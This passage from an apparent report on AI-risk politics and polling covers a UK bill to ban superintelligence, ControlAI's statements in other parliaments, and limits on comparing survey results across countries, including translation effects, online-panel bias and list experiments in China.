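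Fewer parliamentarians have backed a ban. In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Moskva 24's *Эксперт Горелкин назвал маркетингом угрозу ИИ захватить человечество*, citing The Times, says that over 130 supported the bill, but that figure probably counts people who had signed the milder statement.

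Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition of superintelligence in Sobel's British bill, which covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. Under this definition, a translation program that outperforms people would clearly not count. The bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar instead uses human cognitive performance as its standard. Inspectors applying the British definition might not know that a system could overpower the authorities until it had done so, which is presumably why Sobel's bill would also let the government restrict "precursors", the resources that developers need to build a superintelligence.

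The bill will probably fail, because such bills rarely pass without government support. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it was unlikely to make much progress after its second reading, scheduled for 13 November. The government also rejected a "kill switch" for dangerous AI, which Clement-Jones had proposed in the House of Lords.

ControlAI is trying the same approach in other countries. Its German statement names one supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves. It says Germans need protection from superintelligence but calls on Canada to negotiate an international ban, presumably because the text was adapted from a Canadian version. Similar statements in several parliaments are therefore weaker evidence of independent concern than they appear.

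### What limits comparison between countries?

Translation can change the meaning of a survey question, even when every country uses the same questionnaire. A German translator could translate "moderate" risk as *mäßig*, which suggests "not very much", or as *mittel*, which suggests the middle of a scale. On average, 26% of people in the six countries chose "moderate", so the translator's choice of word could change a country's total by several points. People in some countries are also more likely than people in others to agree with a statement or choose the end of a scale, whatever the subject.

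In poorer countries, online panels leave out many people entirely. Ipsos warns that its online samples in countries such as India are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Suppose that 60% of a country's adults are online and half of them fear extinction from AI, while only a fifth of the rest do. The true figure is

$$0.6 \times 50 + 0.4 \times 20 = 38\%$$

but an online poll would report 50%. Weighting may not correct this. The error could also run the other way, since wealthy city dwellers may expect to gain the most from AI. Researchers have also done far fewer surveys in these countries. Dreksler and colleagues describe the Global South as "starkly underrepresented" in the research.

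Self-censorship matters most under authoritarian governments. Researchers can estimate it with a list experiment, which lets people answer without revealing whether they agree with a sensitive statement. Half of the sample sees three harmless statements, the other half sees the same three plus the sensitive one, and everyone says only how many they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive one. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick used this method in China in a study published in 2024. More than 90% of people said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments gave estimates of 50% to 70%.

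In China, voicing fear of AI is much less dangerous than voicing opposition to the Communist Party, and it is hard to say whether self-censorship would raise or lower the level of concern people report in surveys. The government promotes AI as a source of national strength, so people may hide their doubts about it. But the government also says that AI must stay under human control, so people who fear losing control of it can say so by repeating the official position.
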